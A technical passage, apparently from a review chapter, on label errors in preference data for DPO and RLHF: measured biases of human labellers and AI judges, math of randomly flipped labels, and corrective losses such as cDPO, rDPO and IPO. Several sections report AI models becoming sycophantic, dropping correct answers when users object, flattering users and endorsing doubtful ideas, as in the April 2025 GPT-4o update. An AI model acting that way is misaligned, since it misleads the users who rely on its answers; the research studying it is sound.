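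Few developers can run this test on their data. In most widely used preference datasets, no annotator judged the same response twice, and many are published with only one label per pair. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

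## Measurements of systematic bias in human and AI labels

Relabelling exposes many mistakes, but it cannot expose a bias that the old and new labellers share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that labellers often work under the same conditions, which can bias their judgements in the same direction. To detect a shared bias, researchers keep the quality of two responses as equal as they can, vary one feature, and count how often labellers choose the response with that feature.

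### Telling a bias from random error

Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is longer. Labellers without a length bias will choose the longer one about half of the time, however careless they are. If biased labellers would choose it with probability p when they make no slips, a flip rate of ε changes that probability to

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If labellers would choose the longer response in 80% of comparisons (p) and 10% of labels are then flipped at random (ε), the longer response wins 74% of comparisons. As long as ε is below one half, random flips move the share towards 50%, which makes a bias look smaller but cannot create or reverse one. A small sample can still give a false impression. If labellers have no bias, the longer response's share of wins in 100 comparisons will be between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time.

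Position is the easiest feature to test. The researcher shows a labeller the same two responses twice, in opposite orders. Quality cannot explain a changed verdict, because the responses are the same. A labeller who is inconsistent but has no position bias will pick the response shown first both times about as often as the response shown second, whereas a labeller with a position bias will favour one position.

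Measuring bias toward a feature of the text itself requires rewriting the text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Rewriting also changes the wording in other ways, so comparing a rewrite with its original would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of rewriting. They therefore had the model rewrite each altered answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions.

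Even this does not hold quality perfectly fixed. In their example, the padded answer about the benefits of exercise also mentions aerobic activity, exercising for 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, none of which appear in the short version. Someone may prefer the longer answer because of that information.

A regression avoids rewriting and works on labels that already exist. The researcher codes which response in each pair has more of each feature and fits

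P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α_kφ_k),

where φᵢ is +1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The coefficient αᵢ estimates how strongly feature i attracts labellers when all the other coded features are equal. The weakness lies in the features that nobody coded. If long answers are also more accurate and accuracy is not on the list, the regression credits length with the effect of accuracy.

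### Biases in human labels

According to figures in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), chosen responses are on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic-HH and 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. Both gaps are small compared with the variation in length within each dataset. The comparisons also do not control for quality, and a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post.

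Formatting has a much larger effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference data collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for technical jargon was 54.4%. The researchers describe these as human choices, but the collection mixes several datasets, including one designed to teach judges not to rely on such shortcuts, so the percentages may not be typical of human annotators.

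Their controlled rewrites give cleaner evidence. For each of the five features, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers, and the majority decided. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often, which is too strong a preference for sampling error to explain. Across all five features, however, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote was slightly negative, at −0.12, so people don't seem to reward every kind of padding.

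*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first large analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpful part of Anthropic-HH on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human labels, nearly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

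Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. Truthful responses also won more often, other things being equal. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of only 0.24, so agreement with the user probably decides close comparisons more often than it overturns clear ones.

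This regression cannot show that labellers reward agreement with falsehoods, because some of the users were right. GPT-4 also judged which response was more truthful, and any falsehoods it missed would make agreement look more influential than it was. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

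The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. The workers were also not the users who held the misconception. Their errors may be better explained by ignorance than by a preference for agreement, especially as the errors increased with difficulty. The cause hardly matters for DPO, because either one leads labellers to mark the false answer as better.

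Later evidence that people prefer flattery is weaker than the bias's reputation suggests. In controlled rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, as expected if they were indifferent to flattery. The flattery was conspicuous, with phrases such as "your insightful question", and the people judging the answers had not asked the questions.

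In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Using a separate labeller would break this link.

The effect of confident tone is harder to isolate. The agreeing replies in the misconception test were persuasive as well as false, so the human results cannot be used to separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of agreement. Scores from a reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 provide limited evidence. The model scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, and even for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher only 45% of the time. Both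 kinds of correction were true, so the way an answer was written, including its length, had a large effect on the score.

The wording of the instructions and the order of the options can bias human labels. Yeh and colleagues note in their position paper that both can influence annotators more when a topic is subjective.

### Biases in AI judges and reward models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) is usually cited for three biases of AI judges, which tend to favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and their own answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) still cites it for all three.

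To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues showed AI judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. An early Claude model favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. This is a hard test because the answers are similar, and order should matter less when one answer is clearly better.

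The harm position bias does to DPO depends on how the developer orders the answers. If the order is random, the verdicts that depend on position become random noise, which weakens the signal but averages out. If model A's answers always come first, A wins the 30% of comparisons in which the judge picks whichever answer is first, while its rival wins only the 5% in which the judge picks whichever is second, and DPO learns a preference for A's style. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts removes this advantage but requires twice as many judgments.

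Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by taking answers that contained a list and adding a reworded copy of that list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in only 9% of cases, while two weaker judges did so in 91%. Better models still have this problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet departed furthest from human choices on length and vagueness.

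The same AI judges preferred the flattering version of an answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, even with only 100 pairs. A developer who replaces human labellers with an AI judge to avoid human weaknesses may therefore get more flattery in the chosen responses.

The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, a modest preference that would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single model. Their choices correlated positively with the five features on average (+0.36), whereas human choices correlated negatively. The models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. Overall, they chose the flattering version about as often as people did.

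The study also reports that reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of all pairs, but this figure overstates the bias. When people are evenly split over a feature, their majority vote on each pair is close to random, so even an unbiased judge would contradict it about half the time. Consistently picking one version more often than people do is clearer evidence of a judge's bias than frequent disagreement with them.

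Sycophancy in reward models also varies with the prompt. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher for the rest. An average over all prompts would suggest that these models score corrections higher, and would hide the many prompts on which they score agreement higher.

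The scores also predicted behaviour. The researchers drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the selected ones more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second. These experiments used a separate reward model rather than DPO, but they show how biased scores lead to biased replies.

### Does a judge favour its own answers, or better ones?

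A judge's preference for its own text is the hardest of the three biases to establish, because a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons shows no bias if that answer is better in 70% of them.

Zheng and colleagues compared models' judgements with human choices to test whether models are biased towards their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. But both models also favoured some other models' answers, and GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not determine whether the bias exists, but later papers often cite the result without this reservation.

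The human control is imperfect because people may underrate a model's correct but unattractive answers, which makes a judge that rates them accurately appear biased. Questions with checkable answers allow a stricter test, which uses only pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right, so that quality cannot justify choosing its own. The judge may still choose its own answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as when answering, and would choose that answer whoever wrote it. The resulting preference label is equally wrong, even though the cause is not self-preference.

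A third control changes only the style of an answer and keeps its content, so that one model's answer reads like another's. Zheng and colleagues considered this difficult, because rewriting an answer also tends to change its quality. The double rewriting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduces that problem. It also avoids self-preference when GPT-4o is a judge in that paper, because the same model wrote both versions of every answer.

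For training data, it can be enough to know how an AI judge differs from people without knowing why. Xia and colleagues have the judge label pairs that people have already labelled, and use the difference to estimate the judge's bias. They adjust for the possibility that the two sets of responses may come from different models. The estimate combines the effects of favouritism, blind spots and verbosity bias. Because the method treats the human labels as correct, it cannot detect any bias that people and the judge share.

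### Length in models trained with DPO

Models trained on labels that favour a feature should show more of it, and Park and colleagues looked for this effect with length. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic-HH and on the Reddit summaries, with three values of β, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. The answers were on average about twice as long as those in the training data, although the chosen responses in that data were only 5 to 8% longer than the rejected ones. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from the reference model, gave longer answers.

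On Anthropic-HH, the model's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the training data. Their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Because GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, Park and colleagues suspect that much of the early improvement came from the added length.

They then added a length penalty to the reward, which changes the loss to

−log σ(m + α(|y_c| − |y_r|)),

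where |y| is the length of a response and α sets the strength of the penalty. When the chosen response is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, and the model has less to learn from that pair. With the penalty and a low β, the models' answers were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a high β, but won up to about 20% more often. The models could therefore improve in other ways without becoming so verbose.

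DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in that reward on answers the trained model wrote. This difference is harder to explain by labels alone. A developer who checked for length bias only on held-out pairs from the dataset would have missed the correlation.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a similar contrast in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. When they used a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to rank the model's own answers, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Yet the two models in their study had been trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which the chosen and rejected responses differ little in length on average.

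Part of this correlation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens (words or parts of words). Each token adds β log(π/π_ref) to the sum. When the trained model π wrote the answer itself, the expected value of log(π/π_ref) at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to get more implicit reward, even if the labels have no length bias.

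The DPO loss may also make models more verbose. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and presents a modified loss that shortens answers by 10 to 40%. Human labels slightly favour longer responses, but a doubling in length could come from that preference, the loss, or both, so verbose models are weaker evidence of biased labels than they appear.

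### Sycophancy in models trained with DPO

Sycophancy shows the same gap between labels and behaviour. As mentioned earlier, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model abandoned 32% of its correct answers for wrong ones when a user objected after DPO training, up from 12% before it. To test whether the preference data rewarded agreement, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used an AI judge to score every response for agreement with the user's view.

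By the usual measurement, this dataset discourages sycophancy. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one in only 10.6% of cases.

The labels still affected how sycophantic the trained model became. Training on the part of the data that pairs a large model's answers with a small model's produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below the rate before training. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Across 15 pairs of models that supplied the chosen and rejected responses, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. DPO apparently picked up a general difference between the two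 sources, even though few individual response pairs showed it.

Measuring one feature in the labels can miss a bias that DPO will learn. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely changed sycophancy, although the same method works for another unwanted behaviour.

DPO can increase or reduce sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from successive training stages. OLMo 2's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects grew at each stage, including DPO. In Tülu 3, this tendency was highest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it. The Olmo 3 researchers also saw a slight fall in sycophancy at Tülu 3's DPO stage, but it more than doubled when they replaced Tülu 3's preference data with pairs of responses from a large and a small model.

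Such comparisons can mislead if they only count changed answers. A model switches when the user's influence outweighs its first answer's lead over the alternative, and post-training increased this lead by a factor of two to twenty. A model can therefore switch less often just because it has become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. When Yao and colleagues compared answers with equal leads, the difference between OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 remained.

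They also found that models defer to a claim in the prompt before any post-training. Base models are trained only on raw text, and every one they tested gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Preference labels therefore cannot be the origin of this behaviour, although they may strengthen or weaken it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable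 responses.

OpenAI's account fits the evidence on labels, because people who rate a reply in ChatGPT are usually rating an answer to their own prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. They cite the account as consistent with their theory. Feedback from real users may have contributed to this failure at scale, but the account cannot establish how much, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version that lacked the user ratings. The case also differs from DPO on preference pairs, since a thumbs-up rates a single response and OpenAI described reward signals for reinforcement learning.

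### Whether people value the feature

A controlled test can show that a feature influences labels, but not whether that influence is an error. People chose lists over prose in most of the rewritten pairs. They may find lists more useful, in which case a model trained with DPO should learn to write them. But the labels would be the same if they found lists quicker to scan while comparing two answers for pay, and wanted prose when they needed to follow an argument.

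Bharadwaj and colleagues take the human rate as the target, so by their measure a reward model that prefers lists as often as people do is well calibrated. This is a sensible way to find where models differ from people. But it counts a preference for structure as a problem only to the extent that the model's preference is stronger than people's, so it cannot detect a bias in the people themselves.

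Labels are easier to judge on factual questions, because a label that favours a false answer is wrong even if the labeller liked that answer. Much of what researchers call sycophancy is less clear-cut. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may want the model to reconsider, and people may disagree about whether a warm tone is welcome. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they do not evaluate how people perceive the responses. Preference labels do not provide this information either, since they record which answer someone picked but not whether they found it insincere or whether acting on it helped them.

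## Mathematical analysis of randomly flipped labels

Random flips are the simplest label errors to analyse because they do not depend on the content of the responses. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse them for flip rates ε below one half. Their effect on DPO depends heavily on whether the training data contain many labels for each comparison or only one.

### The optimum with unlimited labels

Take two responses A and B to the same prompt, and let p be the probability that an error-free label favours A. As in the earlier calculation for biased labellers, flips change the recorded share of labels for A to

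q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Let m be the margin of A over B. A label for A contributes −log σ(m) to the DPO loss and a label for B contributes −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

The derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − q. It equals zero when

σ(m) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With clean labels, DPO would have reached σ(m) = p. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

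σ(m) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the distance of every preference probability from one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. This factor is positive when ε is below one half, so the response that is truly preferred still gets the higher implicit reward. At ε = ½ the labels contain no information, and above that DPO learns the opposite preference.

This assumes that labels for A and labels for B flip at the same rate. If they flip at different rates, ε₀ and ε₁, the recorded share becomes (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p), as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) notes. An even split is then recorded as uneven.

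The order survives, but the size of the margin does not. Even if A always deserves to win, σ(m) cannot exceed 1 − ε, so the margin cannot exceed

log((1 − ε) / ε).

The table shows the margin that DPO reaches for different true reward gaps.

| True reward gap | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
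| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

With β = 0.5 and two responses that are equally probable under the reference model, a reward gap of 3 should make the better response about 400 times as probable as the other. If 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO makes it only 11 times as probable.

Lowering β would offset part of this, because the log-probability ratios equal the margin divided by β. But no single value of β corrects every pair, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their original size. At 20% flips, that factor is 0.6, while a gap of 5 shrinks to about a quarter of its size. A β low enough to restore the large gaps would therefore exaggerate the small ones.

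Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the trained model earns a higher average true reward than the reference model if the implicit reward ranks all responses in the same order as the true reward, even if its values are wrong. Training in this case moves probability from worse responses to better ones. The result does not establish how large the improvement is.

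### Why flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model

The formula for σ(m) treats each pair separately, but DPO can only fit margins where the margin for A over C equals the margin for A over B plus the margin for B over C. The margins implied by randomly flipped Bradley-Terry labels generally don't add up this way, and neither do those implied by the labels of the earlier labeller who misclicks one time in ten.

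Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.9. Each comparison has log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of 2.20, and these add up to 4.39 for A against C, a win probability of 98.8%. If 20% of the labels are randomly flipped, the first two win rates fall to 74%, and their log-odds add up to 2.09. But the recorded win rate of A over C is 79.3%, which has log-odds of 1.34, so no set of rewards matches all three rates.

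DPO's fit is then a compromise. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each kind, the fitted margins are 0.82 for A over B, 0.82 for B over C and 1.64 for A over C. DPO therefore underestimates the recorded preferences for A over B and B over C, and overestimates the one for A over C.

The ranking is still correct in this example. If labellers compare every pair of responses equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their overall share of wins, and flips move every share towards one half by the same factor.

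When labellers compare only some pairs of responses, random flips can change the ranking that DPO learns, even with unlimited data. For example, four responses A, B, C and D might have true rewards of 7, 6, 3 and 0, with labellers comparing A with D, B with C, and C with D, but never A with B. From clean labels, DPO would recover all four rewards up to a constant. With 20% flips, the learned gap between A and D shrinks from 7 to 1.38. The gaps between B and C and between C and D shrink from 3 to 1.22 each, which puts B 2.43 above D, so DPO ranks B above A. This happens because flips cap the gap that DPO can learn from any one comparison, which shrinks a single large gap more than two smaller gaps with a similar total.

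Random flips average out for responses that labellers compare directly, but not always for responses linked only through other comparisons. In a language model, shared features also link responses to different prompts. Luo and colleagues consider a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. In this model, DPO finds the right direction for the weights if the flips are independent of the features and the features have a symmetric distribution.

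Simulations with 10 to 40% of labels flipped at random suggest that the flips mainly distort the size of the weights. Correcting DPO for the flip rate reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41, but left the error in their direction at 0.38.

### How a few flips cancel the progress of training

The cap on the margin also follows from the gradient weight σ(−m). If the margin of A over B has reached 2, a correct label for A has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. A flipped label for B has a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, and lowers the margin, so it cancels about seven correct labels.

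For pairs in which A always deserves to win, the average push towards A is

(1 − ε)σ(−m) − εσ(m) = σ(−m) − ε.

Flips reduce the average push by ε, however well the model has learned the preference. At m = 2, the average push is zero when ε is about 12%, the same flip rate at which the cap, log((1 − ε)/ε), equals 2.

The same constant matters much less early in training, when the margin m is small. At m = 0 every label has a weight of 0.5, and a flip rate of 10% removes a fifth of the average push. At m = 1 it removes 37%, and at m = 2 it removes 84%. Random flips therefore affect a model less if training stops before its margins grow large.

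### One label per pair

In the analysis so far, correct and flipped labels for the same comparison balance each other. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so this balance exists only if the model treats similar pairs alike. If the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, it can minimise each pair's loss, −log σ(m), independently, where m is the margin of the recorded winner. This loss keeps falling as m grows and has no minimum, so training pushes the margin towards infinity whether the label is correct or flipped.

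*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified a problem that arises when each pair of responses has few labels. If response A beats response B in 80% of comparisons but the dataset contains only one comparison, A's recorded win rate will usually be 100%. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce that rate only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal model then never produces B. Even with three labels, all three would favour A about half of the time.

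Raising β does not help, although β is meant to keep the model close to the reference model. With a higher β, a smaller change in the probabilities produces the same margin, but still no finite margin minimises the loss. β therefore affects how fast the model moves away from the reference model, but not where it ends up.

Azar and colleagues tested DPO with three possible responses and one label for each of the three comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO produced only the response that had won both of its comparisons, for every β they tried. They consider it more common in real data for a response to lose all its comparisons. When there are many possible responses and few labels, most responses appear rarely, and DPO pushes the probability of one that loses its only comparison towards zero, even if it is a good response that lost only because the label was flipped.

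These experiments involved no language model. In practice, language models share parameters across pairs, and developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data, so margins stay finite. The amount of training, rather than the loss, then determines how closely the model fits individual mislabelled pairs.

According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF may be less affected because developers regularise the separate reward model, which keeps its scores finite. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reintroduces a reward model and distils its scores into the language model. The paper acknowledges that this reward model must itself be trained on preference data that may be noisy.

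### A finite target for every label

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the probability of winning a comparison as the reward. DPO's reward corresponds to the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 50% to 90%, but adds only 0.009 to the probability itself. IPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore remains effective even when one response always wins.

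In terms of the margin m, the resulting loss is proportional to

(m − ½)².

Each label now has a finite target margin of one half. The log-probability ratios equal m/β, so β again controls how far the trained model moves from the reference model. With β = 1, a single label makes the chosen response 1.6 times as probable relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 150.

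A flipped label has a target of the same size in the wrong direction. IPO therefore limits how much the model can learn from any one mistaken label, but it treats correct labels the same way.

With unlimited labels, the average loss is q(m − ½)² + (1 − q)(m + ½)², and its minimum lies at

m = q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Random flips shrink all margins by the same factor, exactly as raising β would. When 20% of labels are flipped, multiplying β by 0.6 would restore the log-probability ratios that clean labels give.

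IPO does not estimate the Bradley-Terry reward, so its ranking can differ from DPO's even without label errors. In an example with four responses, Azar and colleagues found that DPO picked a response that beat one rival 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. IPO picked the response that beat each of the others 75% of the time.

### Conservative DPO

Other methods keep the logistic loss and use the flip rate, which the developer must know or guess. From here on, m is again the margin of the response that the recorded label marks as chosen.

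The most direct method gives each recorded label its correct probability. The label is either faithful or flipped, so the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

With unlimited labels, the bracket matches the recorded win rates when σ(m) = p, so this exact likelihood recovers the clean preference.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses a simpler expression. It replaces the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms:

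−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Chowdhury and colleagues show that this is an upper bound on the exact loss. It is also a form of label smoothing, a common technique that replaces a certain label with one that is, say, 90% certain. Since −log σ(−m) = m − log σ(m), the cDPO loss equals

−log σ(m) + εm.

This is the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty on the margin. The gradient weight falls from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε, which becomes negative once the margin passes log((1 − ε)/ε). Even a pair with a single label now has a finite target margin, 1.39 for ε = 0.2, so, as with IPO, the model can't memorise the label by increasing the margin without limit.

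But cDPO does not undo the effect of the flips. The recorded labels have already moved towards one half, and smoothing moves them again:

σ(m) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)²(p − ½).

When a response should win 90% of comparisons but 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO learns a win probability of 74%, and cDPO lowers it further to 64%. cDPO helps prevent overconfidence but increases the bias.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average. Write L(m) = −log σ(m), and try a combination aL(m) + bL(−m). If the clean label has margin m, the recorded label has margin m with probability 1 − ε and margin −m with probability ε. The average of the combination is then

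[(1 − ε)a + εb] L(m) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] L(−m).

For this to equal L(m), the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). The robust DPO (rDPO) loss is therefore

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

This proves that the loss is unbiased, so with unlimited labels it is minimised at the same point as DPO on clean labels, σ(m) = p. It also avoids the conflict with the Bradley-Terry model, because its average over the random flips equals the clean-label loss for all pairs at once.

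Replacing L(−m) with L(m) + m turns the rDPO loss into

−log σ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

rDPO subtracts a term that grows with the margin m, whereas cDPO adds a penalty on it. This raises rDPO's gradient weight to σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2 and m = 3, a label has a weight of 0.05 under DPO, −0.15 under cDPO and 0.38 under rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that rDPO also makes larger updates in the wrong direction on flipped labels, but correct labels outnumber them, so on average it moves faster in the right direction.

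The table compares the losses for ε = 0.2. The last column is for a response that wins 90% of clean comparisons, so the true reward gap is 2.20.

| Method | Loss for one label | Target margin with one label | Margin with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Infinite | 1.05 |
| Exact likelihood | −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] | Infinite | 2.20 |
| cDPO | −log σ(m) + εm | 1.39 | 0.59 |
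| rDPO | −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε) | Infinite | 2.20 |
| IPO | (m − ½)² | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.40 with clean labels) |

None of these methods both recovers the true gap with unlimited labels and limits the margin when each pair has only one label. The lack of a limit is a worse problem for rDPO than for DPO. DPO's weight approaches zero as the margin grows, which slows training, but rDPO's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at 20% flips. The rDPO loss also has no lower bound. At 20% flips and a margin of 10, it is about −3.3, and it continues to fall linearly as the margin grows. A model that can memorise pairs can therefore lower its loss without limit by raising the margin on every recorded label, including the flipped ones.

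Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proof of rDPO's accuracy by assuming that the model's outputs are bounded. In real training, only a short run or a small learning rate limits the outputs. In their experiments, rDPO did better than DPO on labels with added flips, but training lasted only 1,000 steps.

### The cost of flips in data

The main theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues applies to log-linear models, for example a language model in which training changes only the last layer. If d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of labels, the error in rDPO's estimated parameters is at most of the order of

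(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n).

The gap in reward between the trained model and the optimal one depends on ε and n in the same way. This requires the responses in the data to cover all the features that matter. For a full neural network, the bound has an additional term that does not vanish with more data.

The error is proportional to 1/√n, so offsetting the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

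| Flip rate | Error factor | Labels needed, relative to clean data | Smallest rDPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times | 0.13 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 times | 0.33 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times | 0.75 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times | 2 |

The theorem gives an upper bound, so it does not prove that rDPO needs this many labels. But a simple calculation gives the same factor for close comparisons with any method, because flips destroy information in the labels. If A wins 60% of clean comparisons, flipping 20% of the labels at random reduces its recorded share to 56%. The distance from an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. Because the number of labels needed to detect a small difference grows with the inverse square of its size, the flips multiply the labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)².

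The bound also hides a constant that includes a factor of about e^M, where M is the largest margin allowed. This factor is roughly 150 for M = 5 and 22,000 for M = 10. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error changes with the flip rate and the amount of data, but not for predicting the size of the error in a particular training run.

rDPO's loss is also noisier for each label. Using the variance that Chowdhury and colleagues derive, its standard deviation over the flips is m√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε). At a margin of 3 this equals 2 for 20% flips and 7.3 for 40%, while the clean loss at that margin is only 0.05. The correction works by cancelling large positive and negative terms, which requires many similar pairs.

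### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. The recorded win rate of a single comparison is not enough to determine the flip rate, because a recorded win rate of 74% could result from a true preference of 90% with 20% of labels flipped or from a true preference of 74% with no flips.

If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes ε′, setting the derivative of the average rDPO loss to zero gives

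σ(m) − ½ = ((1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε′)) · (p − ½).

An assumed rate that is too low leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected, and ordinary DPO is the special case ε′ = 0. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous. With 10% flips and an assumed rate of 20%, the formula gives a probability above 1 whenever the better response should win more than 87.5% of the time. No finite margin can produce such a probability, so the margin grows without limit, even with unlimited labels.

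Such overestimates are easy to make because the flip rate in rDPO covers only errors beyond the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already assumes in labels. The 25% figure from the audit of Anthropic-HH, for example, includes both.

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need for a flip rate with symmetric losses, in which the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. One example is σ(−m). Averaged over random flips, it becomes

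(1 − ε)σ(−m) + εσ(m) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m).

This is the clean loss, rescaled and shifted by a constant, so it has the same minimiser for any flip rate below one half. However, symmetric losses can recover only which response is better, not by how much. With unlimited labels, the loss is lowest at an infinite margin whether the better response wins 60% of comparisons or 99%.

### Why early training can tolerate many flips

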